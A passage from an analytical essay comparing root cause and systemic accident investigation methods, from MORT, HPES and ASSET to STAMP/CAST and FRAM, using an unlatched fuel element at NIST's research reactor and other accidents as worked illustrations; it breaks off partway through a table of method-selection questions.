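In March 1993 a turbine blade failed at a nuclear plant that the IAEA calls "reference plant 1", and a large fire broke out near the generator. Burning cables cut off the electricity supply, and smoke drove the staff out of the control room. Firefighters needed about an hour and a half to put out the fire, and normal cooling of the reactor returned only after 17 hours.

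The IAEA lists ten occurrences and analyses three of them. The following table gives the form for one of the three, a common-cause failure in which the cable layout did not keep a single fire from disabling several systems.

| Field | What investigators enter | Entry for the fire | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event title | The safety function at risk and the reason | Possible loss of fuel cooling and reactivity control because of a major fire in the turbine hall | |
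| Occurrence | What failed, and whether it was people, a procedure or equipment | The separation of the cables did not prevent a common-cause failure | |
| Latent weakness | The one weakness behind the failure (direct cause) | The cables were too close together | The design department revises the cable routes |
| Contributor to the weakness | Poor quality control before use, or poor maintenance during it | The designers did not appreciate the importance of separation | The engineering director starts a design review |
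| Surveillance deficiency | A failure of detection or of restoration (root cause) | "Known deficiency remained uncorrected" | Station management reassesses the priority of open safety issues |
| Contributor to the deficiency | An inadequate policy for surveillance or for learning from experience | The policy for acting on feedback was inadequate | Station management reviews the policy and how staff apply it |

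The form also has boxes in which investigators judge the plant's own corrective actions: whether they were appropriate, comprehensive and actually carried out.

The root cause here is a failure of restoration. Plant staff already knew about the cables, so more inspections would not have helped. Investigators who recorded only the poor layout would have missed this. But the form does not show who knew, for how long, or what they did instead of fixing the problem. "The policy was inadequate" is a judgement like MORT's "less than adequate", and investigators would still need interviews and records to explain it.

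The analysts chose three occurrences that directly influenced how the fire developed. The occurrences they left out included the first on the IAEA's list, a failure to act in time on international experience of turbine blade failures, even though ASSET is meant to reveal this kind of neglected knowledge. The completed forms therefore explain why the fire did so much damage, but not why the plant had ignored warnings about the blades.

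### The height check at NIST

An ASSET team could analyse either of the two failed checks at NIST. The form below illustrates an analysis of the height check. It is not an official finding, and it assumes that nobody at the centre had tried the new tools on a partly latched element.

| Field | Entry | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The height gauge failed to show that element S-1175 was not fully latched (equipment) | |
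| Latent weakness | With the new tools, a full latch and a partial one gave similar readings | The head of operations replaces the height check with a visual one |
| Contributor to the weakness | The centre adopted the tools without this test | The head of engineering tests every new refuelling tool on a partly latched dummy element |
| Surveillance deficiency | Nobody repeated such a test while the tools were in use (detection) | The refuelling supervisor has the latch checks tried on a dummy element every year |
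| Contributor to the deficiency | The centre had no working programme for tracking and correcting faults | The centre's director sets one up by a fixed date and reports on it to the safety committee |

If an operator had already complained that the gauge was unreliable, the root cause would instead be a failure of restoration, and an annual test would only confirm what people already knew. Investigators would have to look for such complaints before completing this part of the form.

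This form leads investigators to the neglected 2012 recommendation, which they could easily have missed using HPES. They must also specify a test that would have revealed the problem with the gauge in advance. But the knock to the latch, the crew's odd reading and the bypassed clutch would each need a separate form, because the IAEA allows only one latent weakness per occurrence. Investigators using separate forms may overlook how these weaknesses reinforced one another. The 1991 guidelines let investigators weigh several weak aspects and combine them.

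### Groups of recurring events

A single event may reflect an unusual combination of circumstances, while a series of similar ones is better evidence of a gap in surveillance. The first part of an ASSET mission was therefore a review of all the events a plant had reported over the chosen period. According to the IAEA's outline for mission reports, the team recorded how many there were, what kind they were and which had recurred. For the significant ones, it then looked for patterns:

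- Did people, procedures or equipment fail?
- Had the weaknesses been there from the start, or did they develop during operation?
- Did the plant fail to detect the weaknesses, or fail to correct them?
- Were the policy and management of surveillance adequate?

The IAEA recommends a separate correction for each latent weakness but a combined one for the deficiencies in surveillance and policy, since these usually affect more than one event. At NIST, this would mean classifying the 21 earlier cases of unlatched fuel. The main problem would be restoration if staff had usually noticed the loose element, put it back and carried on, and detection if they had usually found it by luck. Many cases would be impossible to classify because the records are sparse, but the sparse records would themselves be a finding about detection, which in the guidelines includes following trends in performance.

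A team that followed the outline too strictly could have missed the pattern. Under the outline, teams select events by their rating on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident). Events of no safety significance are rated below the scale. An unlatched element that caused no damage might well have been rated there and left out of the detailed review. The IAEA's 2002 review recommends tracking near misses and other minor events so that plants can correct weak defences before a serious event. This is the better approach for a recurring fault like the one at NIST.

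### General recommendations without an owner

The participants in the research project behind the IAEA's 2002 review found ASSET least suitable for single events of limited importance. In their experience, it led investigators to root causes high up in management, and from there to sweeping corrective actions that were expensive and for which it was often unclear who was responsible. The participants also thought other plants could learn less from such general advice. Operators of a different reactor can check the gap between two cables, but gain little from reading that another plant should review its policies.

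The IAEA's own examples support part of this criticism. All three forms for the turbine fire end with an instruction to review policy. The plant's most concrete improvements were rerouting cables, giving them fire-retardant insulation, installing fire barriers and moving control panels, all of which address the direct causes. A policy review may still be necessary, because without one the next known fault could also remain uncorrected, but it is hard to tell when a review is complete or whether it has worked.

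The criticism that nobody is responsible for the actions is weaker, because the 1999 instructions require investigators to name who is responsible for each correction and to propose only practical, affordable measures. Naming "station management" hardly solves the problem, however, since several managers can each assume that another will do the work. The NIST form above avoids this by assigning each action to one person.

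The criticism also rests on the participants' experience rather than a measured comparison, and it mainly concerns minor single events. They considered ASSET useful for serious events with managerial causes and for recurring problems. They recommended it for groups of highly significant events at plants whose staff already knew the method, and HPES or MORT for minor single events. They warned that ASSET needs knowledgeable senior staff with practical experience. In 2002 several countries still used it, and a later psychological method for analysing human errors developed from its guidelines.

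### PROSPER

By then the IAEA was replacing the missions with PROSPER (Peer Review of Operational Safety Performance Experience). The method remained available, but the IAEA stopped offering training in it. In PROSPER, a plant assesses how well it learns from its own events and those of others, and outside experts review the result. Plants still have to choose a method for investigating events, because PROSPER does not provide one.

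The IAEA's review gives no reason for this change. One likely reason is that a visiting team can analyse only a few events, whereas a plant that learns well can investigate its own all year round. The change also fits the reasoning behind ASSET, which already treated the plant's ability to find and correct its weaknesses as what mattered most. A PROSPER team at NIST could have asked what the centre had learned from decades of unlatched fuel, but it would not have worked out how element S-1175 came loose.

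## What the comparisons of these methods have found

The table below compares the five methods. Its last row draws on the illustrative analyses of the NIST event in the previous sections, not on official findings.

| | Fault tree | FMEA | MORT | HPES | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The unwanted outcome | Each part or process step | Each harmful transfer of energy | What people did | Each failure of people, a procedure or equipment |
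| Direction of search | Down to combinations of basic failures | Up to the effects of each failure | From failed controls up to management | Back from an action to its circumstances | Back to the weakness, then to the missing check |
| Technical causes | Strong, including shared causes | Strong, one failure at a time | Failed barriers and controls | Moderate | The weakness in the equipment |
| Human causes | An action fails or it doesn't | Possible errors at each step | Whether training and supervision were adequate | Strong | Whether anyone had tested the skill |
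| Organisational causes | Seldom | Seldom | Strong | Weak | Strong but general |
| What it tends to miss | Why a failure happened | Combinations of failures | Why a control fell short | Warnings neglected before the event | How weaknesses reinforced one another |
| Effort | From a short diagram to months of work | Often hundreds of rows | Up to 1,500 items for each energy transfer | 200 to 300 person-hours | A form for each failure, and experienced senior staff |
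| In the NIST event | The two checks shared causes of failure | The height check could itself dislodge the latch | The centre had not acted on the 2012 recommendation | The new tools gave the crew an innocent explanation for an odd reading | Perhaps nobody had tried the new tools on a partly latched element |

Someone who used only one of these methods would probably have missed most of the last row. But the illustrations started from facts that the NRC's inspectors and the outside consultants had already uncovered, so they are weak evidence of what an investigator would have found in February 2021. Better evidence comes from studies of the methods in real use, mainly an IAEA research project, a European survey and two international exercises. The IAEA project, the survey and the earlier exercise left out FMEA. The best evidence on FMEA is still the hospital studies of whether separate teams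 find the same failures.

### The IAEA's research project

From 1998 to 2001, plant operators, regulators, research institutes and the World Association of Nuclear Operators compared investigation methods in a project run by the IAEA. The IAEA's final report gives the number of participating organisations as both 14 and 15. The participants revised a 1993 meeting's assessment of the methods after several more years of use, and they analysed individual events with different methods. They published the resulting lists of strengths and limitations but not the event analyses, so readers cannot check whether two methods applied to the same event led to different causes.

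The participants did not know all the methods equally well. HPES was widely used, while the favourable view of MORT came largely from one country, whose regulator had adopted it for its inspection teams. Specialists in Germany, Hungary, Sweden and Finland also developed their own methods during the project, so some participants may have been judging methods that competed with theirs.

The participants sorted events by safety significance and by whether they were single or recurring, and suggested methods for each combination:

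| Safety significance | Single event | Group of events or recurring event |
|---|---|---|
| Low | HPES, perhaps in a shortened form, or MORT | A combination of ASSET, HPES or MORT |
| High | A combination of ASSET, HPES or MORT | ASSET, at plants already trained in it |

The method suggested for the NIST accident depends on how the accident is classified. Taken alone, it was a single event of high significance, for which the suggestion is a combination of methods. That suits the accident, because HPES could explain the evening crew's decisions and either of the other methods could lead to the neglected recommendation. Taken as the latest in a long series of unlatchings, it was a recurring event of high significance, for which the suggested method is ASSET. The centre had kept almost no records of the earlier cases, so investigators would have had to search for those cases before they could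 use the matrix properly.

The matrix lists MORT among the methods for minor single events, which makes sense only for a shortened version, since the full chart would be too much work. The matrix omits fault trees, although the participants called them "extremely useful" and regarded them as part of many other methods.

The participants recommended choosing among the three methods to suit each event, but warned that investigators need regular practice with each method to stay proficient. A large utility can provide that practice, but a small laboratory that investigates one serious event in ten years probably cannot. The laboratory may do better using one method its staff know well and getting outside help when that method doesn't suit the event.

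### The European survey

Ziedelis and Noel's report for the Joint Research Centre is based on a survey from 2010 and 2011. They sent 47 questions to 79 addressees, mostly nuclear plants, regulators and research or support organisations in the European Union. Only 22 replied, from 13 countries, and six of those left important questions unanswered. Respondents could choose from 18 methods but reported using only nine. The table gives the four most common, with average ratings from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

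| Method | Respondents using it | Overall effectiveness | Suitability for complex, system-wide issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPES | 12 | 3.64 | 3.54 |
| MORT | 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| ASSET | 4 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| MTO | 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

There are too few ratings to show that ASSET is the best method or that HPES, the most popular, is the worst. Ziedelis and Noel warn that they have too little data for statistical analysis. Eleven people rated HPES, but only one or two rated some of the other methods. The ASSET scores look like averages of four answers. If they are, one point less from one of the four people would have tied ASSET with MORT at 4.0. If only two people rated MORT, one point less from either would have put it at 3.5, below HPES.

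Most respondents also rated only the one or two methods that their own organisation used. Each method's score therefore comes from its own users, and hardly anybody could compare HPES with MORT. People who had chosen an unusual method may have been more enthusiastic about it than people who had inherited the standard one.

Some of the answers are hard to believe. Respondents gave ASSET 4.0 for the availability of software, though it had none, and MORT 2.0, though software for it existed. MTO's score of 1.0 for system-wide issues is also odd for a method designed to give organisational factors equal attention, and could be one person's opinion. The scale was ambiguous for several questions. It ran from "bad, low" to "excellent, high", so a 4 for the training a method requires could mean that the training is easy or that there is a lot of it.

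The respondents' written comments are more useful than their scores. HPES users found it flexible and clear but dependent on interviews and the investigator's skill, and some thought it did not examine organisational factors deeply enough. MORT users called it comprehensive but said it took a lot of time and expertise. One complaint about ASSET was that it treated organisational factors too generally. These comments agree with the IAEA project, but the two sources are not fully independent, because Ziedelis and Noel sent their survey partly to people who had attended IAEA workshops.

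The popularity of HPES is weak evidence of its quality. The respondents' organisations had used the same methods for 14 years on average, and 17 of 18 respondents knew of no plans to change. They had chosen their methods on the advice of international bodies, managers or colleagues, or from their own experience, but never because of recommendations in the literature.

### Who does the investigating

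The survey also covered the people on investigation teams. Respondents listed the usual members:

| Usual members | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Technical specialists from the departments concerned | 90.5% |
| Professional investigators or event analysts | 81% |
| Managers | 38% |
| Psychologists or human factors experts | 19% |
| External experts or consultants | 5% |

More than half of the respondents to a separate question said their organisation sometimes called in outsiders, depending on the event, but a typical team consisted of engineers examining their own plant. NIST's first working group was therefore quite normal in being made up of its own technical staff. Such a team knows the equipment well but may share the assumptions that led to the event. Most respondents who had received any training had attended short workshops of two to five days.

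Twenty of the 22 respondents said they could investigate free of pressure. One of the other two wrote that managers might reject uncomfortable findings as "unacceptable", and the other objected that such a question should be anonymous. The 20 positive answers are weak evidence of independence because the questionnaire asked for each respondent's name, position and e-mail address, and investigators in some countries needed clearance from managers or regulators before replying.

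Ziedelis and Noel conclude that success depends less on the choice of method than on how thoroughly people investigate. This is plausible, since a team whose managers discourage it from examining their decisions can fill in a MORT chart or an ASSET form without examining them. But the survey cannot confirm it, because nobody measured how thorough the investigations were or what happened afterwards.

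### Exercises with several teams

A stronger test would have several teams analyse the same accident with different methods. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) describes how the Joint Research Centre planned something close to this for the chemical industry. Eleven volunteer teams began and six finished, using 18 methods between them. They worked from existing reports, first establishing the chronology of an accident, then its direct causes and finally its underlying causes.

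The organisers let each team choose its own accident, and no two finishing teams chose the same one. One team analysed the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005, another the Buncefield fuel depot fire of the same year, and a third the Fukushima nuclear accident and two refinery accidents after the same earthquake. A difference between two methods' results could therefore be due to the accident, the quality of the published report or the skill of the team. Allford and Wood assume that other accidents would give similar results, but the exercise did not test this.

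The teams' ratings of MORT and fault trees illustrate the problem:

| Analysis | Highest level the method could address | Duration | Easy to learn? | Would other analysts get the same result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORT, Texas City | The company | Weeks | To some extent | No answer |
| Fault tree, Fukushima | The staff | Months | No | Yes |
| Fault tree, a Japanese refinery | The government | No answer | No answer | No answer |

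The first two rows suggest that MORT reaches further into the organisation in less time, but how far a fault tree reaches seems to depend on how far the analysts extend its branches. The same team gave both fault tree ratings. In its form for Fukushima, published by the Joint Research Centre, the team limited the method to the technical system and the staff, but for the refinery it included all six levels up to government. The "yes" in the last column is only an opinion, because nobody gave the same accident to a second team to see whether its tree would match.

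The exercise was more informative about the accident reports. Several teams had questions that the original investigators had not answered, and Allford and Wood note that all but one of these gaps concerned underlying causes. For example, many reports contained little about how the company was run. An analyst who first uses a MORT chart a year later cannot go back and interview the managers at the time of the accident. Investigators should therefore choose their method early enough for it to guide the collection of evidence. At their final workshop, the participants generally agreed that every method worked best in combination with others or as a basis for further analysis, much as the IAEA's participants had recommended.

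A newer project may allow a better comparison. *Development of Detailed Questions* (Park and Solberg, 2023) describes a four-year programme that the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, began in 2022 with organisations from 17 countries. In the first year, the members wrote a questionnaire of 40 questions about how investigators identify human and organisational factors. They first proposed their own topics and questions, then checked these against a technical standard that divides an investigation into 27 activities. Their questions covered only 15 of the activities, but some covered matters missing from the standard, such as collecting information on human error and learning from what people did right during an event.

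In the second and third years, volunteers were to re-analyse real events with the methods their own countries use, and then compare their findings. If several countries analyse the same event, this removes the main defect of the chemical exercise, but it does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. If a Swedish team using MTO found an organisational cause that a Spanish team using HPES missed, the reason could be the method, the team's training or what each country's investigators expect to find. To tell these apart, the organisers would need several teams for each method, preferably with teams assigned to methods at random.

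The Nuclear Energy Agency's working group reviewed the outcomes at a meeting from 12 to 14 November 2025, according to the Finnish research centre VTT (2025). The agency expected to publish them in 2026.

### Do investigations prevent recurrence?

A method that reveals more causes is better only if somebody then corrects them and the event doesn't happen again. None of these comparisons checked whether the causes were corrected or whether the events recurred.

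Trends in the nuclear industry do not settle the question. In an October 2012 article for Nuclear Engineering International, Ziedelis and Benoit Zerger wrote that the number of events in high-risk industries showed no downward trend, which they blamed on poor learning from experience. But Park and Solberg cite a steady fall since 2014 in reports to the international incident system for nuclear plants. Better equipment or less diligent reporting could explain such a fall.

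Researchers also cannot simply compare plants that do many root cause analyses with plants that do few, because the reported numbers probably include many quick searches for an apparent cause. According to Ziedelis and Noel, a plant has the resources for three to five thorough analyses a year, or ten at most, yet some respondents claimed to take part in 30 to 80 investigations a year.

An event can recur even after a good investigation. Ziedelis and Noel list four immediate reasons for recurrence: nobody investigated the earlier event properly, the people who needed the lessons could not get them, nobody looked for the lessons, or the corrections were inadequate or badly carried out. A better method of analysis helps mainly with the first. The recurrence of unlatched fuel at NIST is poor evidence against root cause analysis, because the centre seems to have barely investigated the earlier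 cases.

It also takes a long time to tell whether a fix has prevented a rare event. The NRC's inspectors knew of eight unlatchings at NIST in the 29 years from 1981 to 2009, or about 0.28 a year. If they occurred at random at that rate, the probability of none in T years would be e^(−0.28T), which falls below 5 per cent only after about 11 years. So even if the visual check works perfectly, NIST would have to operate for about 11 years without an unlatching before luck became an unlikely explanation. The outside consultants found more cases than the inspectors, so the true rate was probably higher and the wait would be somewhat shorter, though still years. Melted fuel is much rarer, so no realistic period without it would be enough.

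Hospitals have far more events to study, but they have not produced the evidence either. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations* (2023) reviews 11 articles, none of which gave comprehensive data on recurrence. In one of the studies, similar incidents recurred despite several investigations. In another, hospitals had carried out 277 corrective actions. Local managers judged that 84 per cent had made things better or much better, 7 per cent had made no difference and none had made things worse. The rest had no rating. Managers have reason to think well of changes made in their own hospitals, so these ratings are a poor substitute for counting incidents before and after the changes.

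A controlled comparison would be difficult to arrange because most health systems now require root cause analysis after adverse events (*Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*, 2025), so few hospitals could serve as a comparison group. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience* (2026) still treats the effect of root cause analysis on the recurrence of adverse events as an open question.

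### How strong the corrective actions are

Researchers have instead graded the corrective actions by how likely they are to work. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025) uses a scale adapted from the US Department of Veterans Affairs:

- Strong actions depend little on people changing their behaviour. For example, a hospital alters its electronic records so that only a sufficiently senior doctor can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call.
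- Medium actions change policies or working practices, such as the way staff run their safety meetings.
- Weak actions, such as training, depend on people behaving differently.

Many hospital investigations fall short of this standard. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, a study by Kellogg and colleagues found that root cause analyses most often led to training and the reinforcement of existing policy. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* (2024) found that most of the proposals and actions were weak, vague or missing a specific step to take.

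On this scale, a latch that a tool cannot dislodge would rank as a strong action at NIST, the new visual check as medium and better training as weak. This order makes sense because a redesigned latch would protect even an inexperienced crew that made mistakes. But the grades are predictions, not measurements of what happened after hospitals made such changes. They also don't account for whether an action fits the cause. For example, one operator at NIST did not know that a badly latched element could cause a radiation incident, and only teaching can correct that.

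The IAEA's participants were less inclined to rank one kind of correction above another. They observed that two similar plants in different countries might solve the same problem differently, one by changing its procedures and the other by modifying its equipment. They attributed this to national culture. The hospital scale would rank the modified equipment higher. By the participants' criteria, a correction must address the causes, the plant must be able to carry it out on time, and it must not harm other systems or make people's work harder. New equipment can do either, so a plant might still choose to change its procedures.

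Even a strong action has no effect unless someone carries it out. *Experience feedback committees* describes 206 actions chosen by committees in hospital departments. Only 8 per cent were improvements to a device, while 30 per cent were new or revised procedures and 22 per cent were staff training. The committees named a person responsible for 77 per cent of the actions but set a deadline for only 26 per cent. Without a deadline, it is hard to tell when an action is late or when to check whether it has worked.

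## Objections to the search for root causes, and the systemic methods

Comparing methods by the root causes they reveal makes sense only if accidents have root causes. Some safety researchers doubt this and prefer systemic methods, in which investigators ask how a whole system lost control of a hazard instead of tracing causes back to an origin. In *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues call systems thinking the dominant approach in the safety research literature. The nuclear organisations that Ziedelis and Noel surveyed still relied mainly on older methods.

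### Causes have no natural end

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator can always go back another step. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the choice of a root cause is therefore arbitrary. She gives four reasons why investigators stop:

- They reach a familiar kind of event, or a departure from a standard, and accept it as an explanation.
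- They reach the first thing that somebody could correct.
- They run out of information, which often happens when the trail leads to a person's decision.
- They reach a cause that is politically acceptable.

Where investigators stop looking for causes can affect whether people die in a later accident. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor gave way, but the pilot landed the plane. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door. But the door could look properly closed when it was not, and several groups of investigators and engineers had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. The company tried only to stop baggage handlers from forcing the door. In March 1974 the same kind of door opened on a DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

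Leveson sees no firm basis for separating direct causes from contributing ones. These labels can also affect whether a known problem gets fixed. Before an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, similar aircraft had had incidents involving the flight control software. Nobody had labelled the software a cause of those incidents, so the correction was recommended instead of mandatory. China Airlines postponed it, and the crash killed 264 people.

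A related objection is that removing a root cause may not prevent the accident. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whom Leveson quotes, thought that if one cause did not set off an accident, another would later. The 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people, illustrates this. The government blamed a worker who had washed out pipes without a safety disc in place. But managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 °C to 20 °C to match, and halved the maintenance and operating staff. In those conditions, almost any mistake could have started a leak.

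The best defence is that a conventional stopping point can still be useful, because an analysis that ends at something people can correct leads to changes. Sklet accepts that different parties will then stop at different points. A company should trace causes back to failures in its own management, while regulators and government commissions should also examine the regulations. At NIST, the working group examined the centre, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the NRC. This division of work fails if nobody is responsible for investigating the levels outside the organisation, such as its regulator.

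The DC-10 and Bhopal cases are also weaker evidence against this rule than they seem, because McDonnell Douglas and the managers at Bhopal both stopped well before they ran out of things they could correct. McDonnell Douglas could have redesigned the DC-10's door, and the managers could have switched the refrigeration back on. Hollnagel and Speziali describe root cause analysis as the belief that every outcome has a single dominant cause, but that description doesn't fit NIST's list of seven causes or Ziedelis and Noel's advice to find all the root causes the first time.

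Rasmussen's objection still limits what an organisation can promise. Correcting a root cause may block one route to an accident and leave others open, so the claim that a correction "should prevent recurrence" is a prediction that later events can prove wrong.

### Investigators find what they look for

Hollnagel and Speziali think nobody can begin an investigation with a completely open mind, because the method directs attention to some things and away from others. They give the example of a method for examining failed barriers, which in practice leads only to recommendations for stronger barriers. Another of their examples is HERA, a European method for air traffic control, whose users assume that human error is the main cause and look for it before they consider working conditions.

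Investigators can disagree about the cause of an accident even when they accept the same facts. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The approach chart used this letter for Rozo, but the computer used it for a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, including the pilot's haste, the missing check by his colleague, the inconsistent chart, the airline's training and the lack of an international standard. An investigator looking for human error could stop at the first, but Leveson thinks preventing similar accidents requires considering all seven.

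The usual answer is to combine methods, as Sklet recommends for major accidents. This works if the methods make different assumptions. HPES, J-HPES and MTO have a common origin, so a team using all three could miss the same thing with each, much as the two checks at NIST shared a cause of failure. Even very different methods may lead to similar findings if the same engineers apply them all.

Systemic methods don't escape the problem. Someone who begins by assuming that an accident resulted from inadequate control will find inadequate control.

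### Accidents in which the parts work as specified

A part fails when it doesn't do what its specification requires. Leveson points out that accidents can also arise from interactions among parts that all meet their specifications. Software on the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, switched off the descent engines when it received a signal from the landing legs. The signal probably came while the spacecraft was still in the air. The software worked as specified, so making it more reliable would not have saved the lander.

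At Three Mile Island, the operators contributed to the accident by following their training. In other cases, operators have prevented accidents by ignoring their procedures. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She considers FMEA unsuitable for safety analysis, and fault trees inadequate if analysts use them only to look for failed components.

The NIST event was partly of this kind. The coolant pumps and perhaps the height gauge worked as specified, so an investigator looking for broken equipment would have found nothing wrong with them. But the latch check did fail in the ordinary sense.

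Users of the older methods can answer that they already look beyond broken parts. Vesely and colleagues used a fault tree to find a badly chosen timer, and MORT and ASSET investigators can trace an accident to management or a poor specification even if the equipment worked. The objection to FMEA seems too broad, since a team analysing the refuelling at NIST could have asked what a gauge might do to the latch.

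However, neither ASSET nor fault tree analysis offers a clear place to begin when every part performed as expected. ASSET investigators start from something that did not perform as expected, and fault tree analysts include only the interactions they can think of.

### STAMP and CAST

Leveson's alternative has two parts. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a general model of how accidents happen, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a procedure for investigating them with that model. In STAMP, an accident is a loss of control over a hazard, whether or not anything broke. The model has three main ideas:

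- **Safety constraints** are limits on what the system may do. The doors of a train, for example, must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform. Constraints can conflict, because the doors must also open anywhere in an emergency.
- **The control structure** is the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that enforce the constraints. Each controller gives instructions to the level below and receives feedback from it.
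- **A process model** is what a controller believes about the state of the thing it controls. If the belief is false, a reasonable action can be dangerous.

A CAST investigation follows roughly this order:

1. Define the loss, the hazard behind it and the constraints that should have controlled the hazard.
2. Draw the control structure that existed at the time.
3. Establish what happened physically and why the equipment did not prevent it.
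4. For each controller, record its responsibilities, its unsafe decisions, the circumstances and the false beliefs that made those decisions seem right.
5. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
6. Recommend changes to the structure.

Leveson uses a real accident to show why the fourth step matters. A chemical tank overflowed and injured several workers. A control room operator had opened a valve to fill the tank, seen no flow and closed the valve. The investigators wrote that the evidence "should have been sufficient" to show him that the tank was filling. But his panel showed the valve as closed, the flow meter showed no flow, and a colleague at the tank had seen no flow either. An alarm that should have sounded at 7.5 feet did not sound.

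The valve had stayed open, but the panel showed only that the operator had sent the command to close it. He did not know that the alarm was broken. A higher alarm did sound, but he thought the liquid was only just touching the sensor, and he was soon dealing with an alarm elsewhere in the plant. He could have called up trend data, as the investigators suggested, but he had no reason to. Telling operators to pay more attention would do little to prevent a repetition, while a sensor showing the valve's real position would correct the false belief that it was closed.

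HPES investigators would ask much the same questions about this operator, but CAST investigators also ask them about managers, regulators and everyone else in the control structure. In Leveson's longer example, an accident at a chemical plant called Citichem, corporate managers believed that careless employees had caused recent incidents. The city government thought the plant was safe because it had produced nothing worse than bad smells in 30 years. The fire brigade did not know which chemicals were on the site, because the company kept them secret and no law required it to disclose them. The analysis also covers the residents, who had hardly any way to learn about the danger.

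Investigators using such a broad method still have to decide where to stop drawing the control structure. Leveson says that a full analysis of Citichem would continue to the state and federal governments, but investigators could equally go on to the voters who elected those governments.

### CAST applied to the NIST event

The constraint at NIST was that the reactor must not run with an unsecured fuel element. The table is an illustration, not an official finding. Except for the crew's explanation of the odd reading, the beliefs are guesses that investigators would have to check in interviews.

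| Controller | Responsibility | Belief at the time | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening crew, 4 January | Check that the fuel is latched | The new tools explain the odd reading | A view of the latch |
| Operators, 3 February | Stop the start-up if the reactor behaves abnormally | The fuel has passed its checks, so the oscillations are harmless | A numerical limit on oscillations |
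| The centre's managers | Provide checks that work and crews who can do them | The checks are adequate | Records of earlier unlatched fuel; a test of the new tools |
| NRC | Make sure that NIST meets the terms of its licence | NIST does the checks properly | Watching a latch check |

Most of these facts came up in the earlier analyses, but looked like separate faults there. CAST makes it easier to see a common pattern, in which people at each level relied on a check below them and had no good way of knowing whether it worked. The visual check that NIST introduced gives the operators better information, but does little by itself to inform the managers or the NRC. To inform them, the centre would also need to report every unlatched element, and the NRC's inspectors would need to watch some of the checks. CAST's main addition is the regulator, which the stop rules of HPES and ASSET would normally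 exclude.

### AcciMap and FRAM

AcciMap is Rasmussen's method for showing an accident on one diagram. Sklet reproduces the levels it is based on: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff and the work itself. Investigators place each decision or condition at the appropriate level and draw arrows from it to whatever it influenced. For the NIST event, federal pay rates would be near the top, the NRC's inspections below them, then the centre's staffing and choice of tools, and the failed checks at the bottom.

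Rasmussen mapped the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, so the crew had filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The first officer had left the doors to a colleague to keep to the schedule, and the captain could not see them and had no indicator light. A sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open, so the doors alone don't explain the disaster. The people responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable had made decisions without knowing how they would combine. An ordinary failure also contributed, since the man who should have closed the doors was asleep.

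An AcciMap shows how far an accident's origins extend, but its arrows don't show why a decision seemed sensible. Investigators who want to know that also need CAST or HPES.

Investigators use FRAM, the Functional Resonance Accident Model developed by Erik Hollnagel, to look for unexpected combinations of normal variations in work. They first identify the functions that people and machines perform and describe each one by its input, output, timing, control, preconditions and resources. They then work out how much each function varies, how the variations could reinforce one another, and how to dampen them.

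At NIST, operators routinely switched the coolant pumps on and off, and start-ups could be delayed. Three other latches were also only partly turned, which suggests that imperfect latching was fairly normal too. Together, these variations could move an element out of the coolant flow. Repeating the latch check after a set number of pump starts could dampen them. According to Hollnagel and Speziali, FRAM has no list of causes to choose from, so its users need extensive experience of the industry and of human and organisational factors.

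Critics of root cause analysis also disagree with each other. Hollnagel calls traditional safety work Safety-I and contrasts it with his own approach, Safety-II. In Safety-II, people also study why work normally goes well. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

### Matching the method to the system

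Hollnagel and Speziali classify methods by the systems they suit, and don't claim that one method is best for everything. They use two dimensions, coupling and tractability, adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a tightly coupled system, an event in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to absorb it. A system is tractable if people know how it works and can describe it simply before it changes, which is true of a post office but not of a hospital emergency department.

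| | Tractable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | MTO; CREAM, for analysing the conditions in which people lose control; the Swiss cheese model, for weaknesses that line up across several defences | STAMP, FRAM |
| **Loosely coupled** | Root cause analysis, HINT/J-HPES, HERA, barrier methods | None |

They placed root cause analysis among the methods for loosely coupled, tractable systems because investigators can trace causes backwards only if they can describe the system, and can trust a correction only if the same trouble is unlikely to spread by another route. The empty cell is for social systems such as universities and research companies, which had had too few notable accidents to prompt anyone to develop a method.

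Nuclear plants as a whole are tightly coupled and more or less intractable, but most of their incidents involve only a part of the plant. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate therefore considered MTO and CREAM suitable for the majority of incidents. To choose a method, investigators answer six questions about the accident. The answers for NIST are illustrations:

| Question | Answer for NIST |
|---|---|
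| Had something similar happened before? | Yes, fuel had come unlatched many times |
| Was the organisation prepared to respond? | Partly; the shutdown was automatic, but the procedure set no limit for oscillations |
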